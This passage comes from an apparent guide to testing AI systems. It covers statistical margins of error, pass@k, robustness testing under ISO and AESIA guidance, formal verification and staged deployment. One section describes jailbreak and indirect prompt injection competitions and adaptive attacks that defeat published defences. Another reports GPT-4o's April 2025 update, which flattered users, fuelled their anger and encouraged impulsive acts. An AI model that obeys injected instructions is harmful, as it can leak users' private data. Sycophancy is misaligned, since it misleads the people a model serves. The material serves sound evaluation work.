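These formulas assume independent cases. If a test set has ten scans from each of 100 patients, a model that misreads one scan of a patient will probably misread others of the same patient. When each patient contributes m cases and the errors within a patient have a correlation of ρ, a sample of n cases is equivalent to only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 scans are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and the margin of error on a 95% score grows from 1.4 points to 3.2. A similar problem arises with a fleet of cars that all run the same software, because a situation that one car mishandles would probably cause the same error in the rest.

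Small subgroups are also difficult to test. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's documentation to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it will be used. If a group makes up 50 of the 1,000 test patients, a score of 95% for that group has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. At 2% prevalence, only one of those 50 patients would have the condition, so the test would show almost nothing about sensitivity. The provider and deployer may have to recruit more patients from the group.

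Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a model performs equally well for 20 groups and the provider tests each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one spurious difference is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. One remedy AESIA lists is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With this correction, the provider needs more cases to detect a real difference.

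Developers can also make a test set less reliable by using it repeatedly. If 20 versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 95% and make independent errors on the same 1,000 cases, the best will typically score about 96.3%. A developer who picks that version and reports its score overstates its accuracy, because the difference is due to luck. AESIA therefore tells providers to tune a model on a separate validation set and keep the test set out of it. Its worked example is a system for spotting false complaints, whose developers compute a digital fingerprint of each complaint's text to make sure that no complaint appears in both training and test data. An exact fingerprint would miss a copy with one word changed.

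This kind of overlap is hard to avoid with large language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of web text, which may include published test questions and answers. A model can then score well from memory. A larger test does not help if its questions have leaked too, since it only narrows the interval around an inflated score. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

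### Success once and success every time

Generative models add another source of chance. They produce outputs by sampling from probabilities, so a model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. By default this sampling comes with no guarantee of correctness, as Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, notes. Evaluators can measure how often a model succeeds at least once in k runs, written pass@k, or how often it succeeds in all k, written pass^k. If each run succeeds independently with probability p:

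pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds on 95% of runs is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but its chance of succeeding on all eight is 0.95^8, or about 66%. To have a 95% chance of succeeding on all eight, it would need a success rate of 99.4% per run. Measuring whether a model succeeds at least once is sensible when someone can easily recognise a good answer, such as code that must pass a set of checks. If software acts on every output without review, the model has to be right every time.

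Real errors are rarely independent. A model that always fails the same 5% of questions also averages 95% per run, but it gets all eight runs right on 95% of questions. NIST's researchers found a similar difference between two sets of questions, though a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. The models were more consistent from run to run on each question when solving word problems about simple tables than when evaluating logical arguments, but their performance varied more between questions.

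Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers kept only questions that at least three of four human volunteers solved, then wrote three close variants of each, which gave them 136 families of four, or 544 questions. They ran 18 models six times on every question and used the results to estimate pass^4, the chance that four tries at a question are all correct. A model with five correct answers out of six gets 83% for a single try but only 33% for pass^4, because 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs leave out the wrong one. For each family, they multiplied the four pass^4 scores to estimate the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

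The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and all five could solve at least one question in every family. But they averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be correct. The stricter measure also separated models that had looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on all 16 (63.0% against 92.4%). Part of that gap came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

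If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its 97.8% would have fallen to 0.978^16, or about 70%. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half came from inconsistency between runs. Retrying could fix only the shortfall from inconsistency.

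Questions within a family are similar, so Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families when they calculated their intervals. Even a perfect score on all 136 families gives an interval of 97.3% to 100%. On the 18 families that test reasoning and language, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9%, with an interval of 72% to 100%, which is too wide to support much of a claim. To limit leaks, the researchers published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private.

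The researchers chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores are not error rates for everyday use. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Volunteers working without tools answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked the volunteers to answer repeatedly.

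The results also depended on how much reasoning each model did before answering, which users can often adjust. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 92.4% of the time at its highest setting, but 74.3% of the time at its low setting. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. A deployer who lowers the setting to save money needs test results for that setting.

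## Testing robustness to changed, noisy and hostile inputs

A margin of error applies only to cases like those in the test. After deployment, a camera may face fog, callers may phone from noisy streets, and someone may send an email written to hijack the program that reads it. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when inputs or conditions change in these ways. To test it, a provider has to decide which changes matter, measure how the model responds to them, and set a limit on how much worse the results may get.

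Much of the guidance comes from ISO/IEC 24029, a series by two international standards bodies on neural networks (models built from layers of simple calculations). Part 1 gives an overview of the methods (ISO, 2021), and Part 2 covers mathematical proof (ISO, 2023). Part 3, drafted in December 2025, covers statistical testing (ISO, 2025). ISO closed the vote on Part 3 on 28 April 2026 but has not yet published it.

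### Inside and outside the domain of use

ISO separates robustness inside the domain of use from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English are all unusual but inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrians doesn't commit the provider to supporting them, but it shows a buyer what to expect if Austrians use it.

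A change in the mix of inputs can also change a model's average accuracy, even if no single input is unusual. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 90% of words right for men and 96% for women. With equal numbers of men and women, it averages 93%. At a company where 80% of callers are men, it averages 91.2%.

The provider defines the domain in which a system is meant to operate, so it can respond to a bad result by excluding the conditions that produced it. If a driving system performs badly in fog, the provider can declare that the system is not for use in fog. But a statement in the manual doesn't prevent the system from driving in fog. The system has to recognise fog and hand control to a driver, and its ability to detect fog needs a separate test.

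### Four properties to test

Maintaining performance can mean different things for different systems, so ISO distinguishes four properties. Stability means the output stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a classifier that labels a photo "car" should still do so when someone rotates the photo by up to five degrees.

Sensitivity here means how much a model's output changes when its input changes. The share of real cases a model detects is also called sensitivity, but is a separate measure. ISO (2022), in an earlier draft of Part 2, described stability as not responding to noise and sensitivity as responding to informative changes. In its guide to robustness, Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an insulin pump, whose dose must vary with the patient's readings but stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

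Relevance describes which parts of the input drive the output. A model that detects pneumonia from a label printed in the corner of the X-ray instead of from the lungs will fail at a hospital that prints different labels. Engineers can estimate how much each part of an image influences the output, but ISO warns that each estimate applies to only one input and that people interpret them subjectively.

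Reachability is whether a system that acts repeatedly can end up in a particular state. For example, when a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, each small steering error changes what the camera sees next, so a network that does well on separate images may still steer the aircraft onto the grass. Testers therefore need whole sequences of actions. They can easily miss a rare sequence that ends badly, so ISO advises using statistical tests for reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small.

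### Measuring the drop in performance

The simplest method in the draft is to run the same performance test under normal and changed conditions and calculate the drop in score. The tester sets the largest acceptable drop beforehand, and the system passes if the measured drop is smaller.

Suppose a model that recognises pedestrians is right on 94% of clear images and 86% of foggy ones, and the provider allows a drop of at most 5 points. The drop is 8 points, so the model fails. If each figure comes from 1,000 independent images, the margin of error on the drop is about 2.6 points, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.4 points, is above the limit. With 200 images of each kind, the margin would be about 5.8 points and the failure much less certain.

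An overall average would have hidden the problem. If 5% of driving takes place in fog, the model's average accuracy is 93.6%, only slightly below its 94% in clear weather, although its error rate is more than twice as high in fog (14% against 6%).

This method needs two sets of labeled data, one for each condition. If the sets come from different sources, something other than fog may explain the drop. For example, if the foggy images show country lanes and the clear ones show city streets, the test partly measures the difference between lanes and streets. Pairs of photographs taken from the same spot in both kinds of weather avoid this problem but are harder to collect. The provider also needs to set a minimum score in fog as well as a maximum drop, because a model that falls from 70% to 68% would easily pass a limit on the drop but should not be used in a car.

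Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include an example with real changes in the data. Two researchers in Romania, Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, trained networks to read German road signs and then tested them on signs from Belgium and China. These are the results for two of the networks:

| Size of input images | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
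|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

The first network made about five times as many errors on Chinese signs as on German ones. It did better than the second network on German signs but worse on Chinese ones, so a buyer who relied on the German results would have chosen the wrong network for Chinese roads. Both networks would probably do worse on real roads than these figures suggest, because the tests included only the types of sign that also exist in the German data, 23 of the 62 Belgian types and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones. On a real road, the networks would also have to classify the other types, and would give each of them a German label.

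### Testing a defined change

If engineers understand a change well enough to reproduce it, they can apply it to ordinary inputs and count how often the model responds badly. In CheckList, a method for testing language software, a stability test swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a message, and checks that the output stays the same. A sensitivity test for a model that rates the mood of a text adds a positive phrase and checks that the positive rating does not fall by more than a set amount.

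These are metamorphic tests, which compare a model's outputs with each other instead of with a known answer. The tester needs only unlabelled inputs and a way of changing them, and can therefore run a very large number of tests with little effort. The threshold is the largest share of tests that the model may fail. If the provider sets it at 2% and typing errors change the output for 300 of 10,000 messages, the failure rate of 3% is too high.

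Metamorphic tests can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. A program that rated every message as neutral would pass every stability test. Metamorphic tests also cover only changes that somebody has thought of and been able to imitate, and artificial fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect the model's output. Sometimes the change also alters the correct answer. Replacing one word can turn "I was not hurt" into "I was badly hurt", so the output should change.

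Problems can also occur together: fog and darkness might each lower a model's score by 3 points alone, but by 15 when combined. ISO requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations. It also recommends retesting when engineers move the network to other hardware, because rounding its numbers more coarsely to save memory or power can change the outputs.

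### Estimating the probability of a violation

Some changes have too many variants to cover with a short list of tests. Raindrops, for example, can land anywhere on a lens, in any number and size. For such changes, the draft includes a method that treats the variation as random and estimates the probability that it will break a stated property, such as "the label stays the same". The system passes if this estimate is below a critical probability that the provider set in advance.

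Random sampling is slow for measuring rare violations. To show that a violation happens less than once in a million variants, a tester would need about three million variants without one, by the rule of three. Multilevel splitting is faster. The tester generates 1,000 random patterns of drops, scores each by how close it comes to changing the label, and keeps the tenth that come closest. The tester then generates new patterns similar to those and repeats the selection. If it takes six rounds to reach patterns that change the label, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the tester has needed several thousand patterns instead of millions.

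The method needs representative inputs and a realistic description of how they vary, which is the hardest part to get right. If real drops are larger than the simulated ones, the estimate may be far too low. The method can find actual failures for engineers to study, but it provides no guarantee. A failure probability of one in a million also applies only to random variation, and an attacker who searches for a pattern that causes a failure may find one quickly.

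The draft also lists measures of how uncertain a model's outputs are, on the grounds that a robust model's predictions stay steady. These measures are weaker evidence of robustness, because a model can consistently give a wrong answer a high probability. Two other methods, which measure how well the data separate into classes and how complex the model's outputs are, are useful only for comparing models. ISO advises against using either alone to decide whether a single model is robust.

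### Proving that small changes cannot alter the output

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. In the process ISO describes in Part 2, engineers write the network as a mathematical function, state the requirement precisely, and run a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

One common technique calculates with ranges. For example, a tiny network might compute y = 2x₁ − x₂ and label an image "car" whenever y is above zero. If noise can put x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, then y is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The label is therefore "car" for every combination, including those nobody tested. In a real network, the program carries the ranges through many layers, and they tend to become wider than the range of outputs the network can actually produce. If the final range crosses zero, the program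 splits the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again, which can take a very long time.

Most such proofs are local, meaning that they cover small changes to one test image. Global proofs cover every valid input. They are more practical when each input variable has a clear meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where engineers can state which distances and speeds are possible.

Results from the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues ran, indicate what the technique can handle. The winning program proved 1,982 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe had 138 million parameters, but some of its tests allowed only a single pixel to change. The networks based on transformers, the design behind most language models, had two or three layers and were about 60% accurate on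 ordinary images. Tests of these networks allowed each pixel value to change by one brightness step out of 255. Some language models are thousands of times larger than any network described here.

The proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Many of the programs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold for the network when it runs.

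### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around the limit on size by changing the classifier. The new, smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the most common label. They proved that no change to the image smaller than a certain radius R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

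R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The original model gives the most common label with a probability of at least p_A, and any other label with a probability of at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1:

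R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof is based on the least robust model that could have produced these probabilities. With two labels, that model divides all possible images with a flat boundary, and the original image lies 1.28 standard deviations from it, on the side where 90% of the noisy copies fall. If an attacker moves the image by 0.3 straight towards the boundary, the share of copies on the original side falls to about 75%. At 0.64 the share reaches 50% and the label can change. Every other model with the same probabilities is at least as robust, so the guarantee covers all attacks within the radius, including unknown ones.

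The tester has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 0.997 for p_A, and R is about 1.37. Proving a larger radius requires more copies or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, with a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

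### Why a proof says little about fog

The radius measures total change, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or every value by less than half a step, which nobody would notice. A light fog that brightened every value by 20 steps would move the image a distance of about 30, nearly 50 times the guaranteed radius. The model might still recognise the picture, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

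The proof applies even less to a new hospital, whose X-rays show other patients and so are not slightly altered copies of the test images. The hospital could calculate a new radius for each X-ray as it arrives, but this would show only that small changes would not alter the answer, which could still be wrong. For example, the Romanian road-sign networks were also entered in the competition, with 45 properties to be proved about small pixel changes to German signs. Even if a program had proved all 45, the two networks in the table would still have misread between a sixth and a fifth of the Chinese signs.

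Proofs and drop tests therefore cover different risks. A provider worried about tiny, deliberate changes to images should want a proof if the network is small enough, while one selling to hospitals in another country needs a drop test on data from those hospitals.

### Attacks on language models and agents

Adversarial testing means looking for inputs that make a model fail. For image classifiers, ISO suggests measuring how often the model errs when an attacking program can change each image by up to a fixed amount. This method works poorly for language models, because an attacker can write anything and has no reason to stay close to an ordinary message.

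Two kinds of attack are common. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. Indirect prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can act by using software tools. An agent that only summarises a malicious email may mislead its user, but one that can also send emails may leak private data.

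The best measurements come from public competitions with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules they were supposed to follow. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and participants got every model to break every rule tested at least once. When the organisers reused a selected set of attacks, a single try per rule was enough to break 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

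*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

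If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 140 attempts on the first model and 8 on the second. The difference helps a defender, but software can make 140 attempts in minutes. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants were apparently not running out of ideas.

These rates do not predict how often attacks will succeed in real use. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information real attackers usually have to find out, but they could not adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent. They also chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people strongly affected the results. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and their developers have since released newer models.

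### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

Running a list of known attacks against each new model or defence takes much less work than devising new attacks. If 1,000 attacks from such a list all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below 0.3%, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source as the list. The bound does not cover attackers who see an attack fail, because they will change it and try again.

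In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attackers had success rates near zero against most of these defences in the original evaluations. When the team tuned its attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

More recent tests had similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable, so the rate across all cases would probably be lower.

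A list of attacks can also be out of date before anyone tests a defence with it. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have received an excellent score on that model. Adaptive attacks succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that blocked the fixed attack. Some defences also made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks, so a provider should measure both attack success and ordinary task performance.

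An adaptive test that finds nothing does not prove a system is safe either, because the attacker may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tested it with an automated attacker, but the attacker never got enough feedback to improve. The paper does not count this result as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. That was the right decision, and it makes the paper's other results easier to trust. A buyer reading a claim of robustness should check who attacked the system, what they knew about its defences, and how many attempts they had.

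### A worked example from Spain

AESIA wrote its robustness guide for providers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The guide is not binding and is meant to help until a European standard on robustness is ready. It sets out six steps: choose the robustness requirements and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider goes back to whichever step can fix the problem.

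One of the guide's examples is again the system for spotting false complaints filed at police stations. The risk analysis found that a few words might change how the system classifies a complaint. The worst error would be to label a true complaint as false, because the police might then mishandle it. AESIA therefore has the provider select equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly replace 5% of the words in each with words from a broad Spanish vocabulary, and compare the system's outputs for the original and altered versions.

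In a complaint of 200 words, this changes 10 words. Suppose the provider takes 200 true complaints that the system labeled correctly and makes five changed copies of each. If the system labels 30 of the 1,000 copies as false, its failure rate is 3%. The example includes no pass mark, so the provider has to set one before the test. The system would fail if the provider allowed at most 1%. The provider should also count how many of the 200 original complaints have at least one mislabeled copy, because failures spread over 30 complaints suggest a general weakness, while 30 failures from only six complaints suggest something unusual about those six.

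The test takes little effort and addresses a risk the provider had identified. But random words produce strange sentences, and real complaints vary in other ways, such as spelling, regional vocabulary and how much the police officer rewrites. The provider could add tests for each of these. People who file false complaints also have a reason to learn which wording gets past the system, and random changes do not imitate such deliberate wording.

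AESIA supplements this test with what it calls an incomplete formal method. The provider builds a function from word counts that gives the right answer for every complaint in a control group, then compares the function's answers with the system's, including on complaints outside that group. The comparison may reveal odd results worth investigating, but it does not prove that the system's output holds over a range of inputs, which is what formal verification means in the ISO series.

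The guide's other example is a system that ranks employees for promotion. Some employees have incomplete records, which could unfairly lower their ranking. In AESIA's solution, the system lists everyone with less information than average so that staff can complete their records. It also produces an alternative ranking that fills the gaps with estimates based on employees whose records are complete. The provider keeps testing and adjusting the system until it reaches the desired robustness, so the final check would need fresh data.

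## Testing the model in the software and workplace it will join

Engineers usually run robustness tests on the model alone, with complete inputs and no user waiting for the answer. The provider and the deployer also have to test the whole system, including the people who use it, in the setting where it will run.

### Following a request through a live system

A sepsis alert depends on several steps in the hospital's software, and any of them can go wrong. When a blood result arrives for a patient covered by the alert, the software collects the patient's data and converts it into the numbers the model takes as input. It sends them to the model, receives a risk score and uses the score to determine whether to alert a nurse.

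The inputs may be missing or wrong. If a laboratory changes its unit for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, every value rises about 88-fold. Software may also turn a blank field into a misleading zero. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a testing checklist from Google, recommends recording what each input should look like so that a program can check it automatically. An adult's height, for example, should be between one and ten feet.

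A range check can't catch a value that is plausible but wrong. Such values often come from training/serving skew, which happens when developers calculate an input one way for training and another way in live use. A developer might train the sepsis model on each patient's highest heart rate of the day, taken from complete records, while the live software has only the readings taken so far that day. To find skew, engineers save a sample of live inputs, recalculate them with the training code and check that the two sets match exactly.

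The server may run the model with less numerical precision than the developers used. Suppose the software stores each risk score in eight bits, which allows only 256 values between 0 and 1, and raises an alert above a risk of 4.76%. A patient with a risk of 4.8% should trigger an alert, but the software rounds the score to the nearest available value, 12/255 or 4.71%, so no alert appears. The same happens to everyone with a risk between 4.76% and 4.90%. These missed alerts may barely change average accuracy, so engineers should run the same cases at both levels of precision and count how many decisions differ.

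Slow responses caused trouble at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the patient's record while the clinician fills it in, and warns the clinician about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses became much slower as more clinicians used the tool at once. Penda's tests before release missed the slowdown, and staff discovered it only by watching clinicians work. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response below three seconds. Speed mattered because clinicians often explained the next steps to the patient soon after deciding on them, and found it awkward to take them back. A load test, which sends as many simultaneous requests as the tool will receive in its busiest hour, could have exposed the problem earlier. The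 test should also measure the slowest responses, since the average can be three seconds even when one response in 20 takes half a minute.

Permissions can fail too. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that, during a later trial at Penda, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it. In a trial, such an error makes the comparison between clinicians with and without the tool less reliable. In ordinary use, a similar mistake could show a patient's record to the wrong person. Testers can look for these errors by logging in under each role and trying everything that role should not be able to do.

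If the model does not answer, the software needs a fallback, such as an older model, a simple rule or a message telling staff to assess the patient themselves. Showing nothing is dangerous because a nurse cannot tell whether the sepsis model has crashed or the patient is at low risk. In a milder case, an early version of AI Consult displayed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming, until Penda added a green tick. To test a fallback, engineers have to cause the failure deliberately, for example by disconnecting the model and checking what appears on the nurse's screen.

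Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. In Penda's tests, closing a warning about one part of the record could trigger a check of notes the clinician was still writing. The unfinished notes then produced another warning, and closing that one started the cycle again. Small failure rates also add up. If a request passes through six steps that each succeed 99.5% of the time, and the failures are independent, about 3% of requests fail.

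### The ML Test Score

Google's checklist has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and sharing the results, or a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for the model, 4 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring therefore scores 1, which on this scale means the system may have serious gaps in reliability. A score above 3 is appropriate for mission-critical systems, and one above 5 is exceptional.

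Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no more than 80% of them used any one of the 28 tests. One team discovered that the thousand-line file that created all its model's inputs had no tests. Another was confident that its speech system could not be biased because it handled only sound waves, until the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The check for training/serving skew was among the least used, although skew had caused problems in production for many teams.

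A team earns points for running tests, whatever the results. Every test also has equal weight, so a team can collect six of the seven monitoring points without checking for skew. Breck and colleagues found that the scores broadly agreed with other impressions of how reliable the systems were, but a count of later failures would have been stronger evidence.

### What language models and agents add

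The checklist mainly covers models that a team trains itself and whose answers it can mark right or wrong. Many organisations now use another company's language model and control it with a prompt, a set of written instructions. The prompt needs testing like any other code. Penda set the sensitivity of its alerts by adding examples to the prompt, so that missing vital signs triggered a red warning. The first version raised too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories, so Penda had to make it more lenient. A deployer should repeat such tests whenever the supplier releases a new version of the model, because the same prompt may produce different behaviour.

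Free text rarely has a single correct answer, so people have to judge a sample of outputs. Before developing AI Consult further, Penda's quality team scored 100 outputs of an earlier version from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to assess, and the other 99 scored at least 3. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful outputs could still have been as high as about 3%, which is a lot for a network with more than 1,000 visits a day.

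Testers have to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. For example, if a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, an agent that tries again may pay twice. Testers can cause that timeout in a copy of the system with fake accounts, then count the payments. The training chapter *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends giving software containers only the privileges they need, a rule that suits agents well. It also suggests using a digital fingerprint to confirm that the deployed model is the approved one, filtering personal data out of the outputs, and keeping a safe backup model for emergencies.

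### Replay, shadow running, canary releases and A/B tests

Teams usually expose a new version to real conditions in steps, because each step carries more risk than the one before.

| Method | How it works | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Engineers run recorded requests through the new version | Crashes and changed answers | Live data that arrives late or never; users' reactions |
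| Shadow running | The new version processes live requests, but users never see its outputs | Faulty inputs, slow responses, too many alerts | Users' reactions and their consequences |
| Canary release | The new version handles a small, growing share of live requests | Incompatible software and large rises in errors | Small effects and rare harms |
| A/B test | Users or requests go to the old or new version at random | Differences in whatever the team measures | Anything the team does not measure; rare harms |

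Replay takes little effort, but stored records are tidier than live ones. If a hospital files a blood result under the time of the blood draw, a replay may give the model the result an hour before it was available. Replay is even less reliable for agents, because if the new version sends an email that the old one never sent, the recording contains no reply.

Shadow running avoids the first problem because the model receives its data live. It also makes accuracy easier to measure, because the model doesn't affect patients' outcomes. After release, a nurse may act on a correct sepsis alert and prevent the illness, which makes the alert look like a false alarm.

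Penda ran AI Consult on every visit, but in shadow for half the clinicians, who did not see its warnings and served as a comparison group. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who saw the warnings were acting on few of them. Penda could not have learned this by running the tool only in shadow.

A canary release is good at finding severe faults. If a new version fails on one request in five, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the first 20 requests will fail. Breck and colleagues describe a recurring fault of this kind, in which a new model needs a software component that older servers lack, so those servers fail to load it.

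Smaller faults take far more requests to detect. Suppose 1.0% of requests fail under the old version (p₁) and 1.5% under the new one (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, the number of requests needed in each arm of the test is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.01478) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

At 100 requests an hour for each version, the test would take more than three days, and longer if many requests came from the same users. Detecting a rise in a failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 requests for each version.

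The formula also applies to outcomes such as complaints or user ratings, but the team has to choose an outcome that matters. Breck and colleagues suggest giving a small group of users a slightly worse model. If their experience does not get worse, the offline score the team has been trying to improve is probably a poor guide to the product's quality.

Rolling back to the previous version limits the damage once somebody notices a fault, but it can't recall an email that an agent has sent or undo a treatment that a patient has received. Teams should practise rollback before they need it.

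### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these methods before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged such behaviour. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none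 named sycophancy as the problem. The company chose to rely on the favourable figures over these impressions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

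OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests may have caused the problem together. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal, and the A/B tests also relied partly on those ratings. A model trained to win approval tends to do well in a test that measures approval, so the A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

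Afterwards, OpenAI said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the A/B results were good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It did not publish the A/B figures that had persuaded it. Blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would be impractical, but a team can test for the problem the tester suspects. OpenAI's testers could have written a few hundred prompts for which the flattering and honest answers differ, then compared the old and new versions within a day or so.

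### Eye screening in Thailand

Even a system that runs without faults may not help the people who use it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of this problem. The Google team observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a model to screen photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Before the model was introduced, nurses usually emailed photographs to a specialist in batches and waited one to two weeks for the results, whereas the model could produce a result almost immediately.

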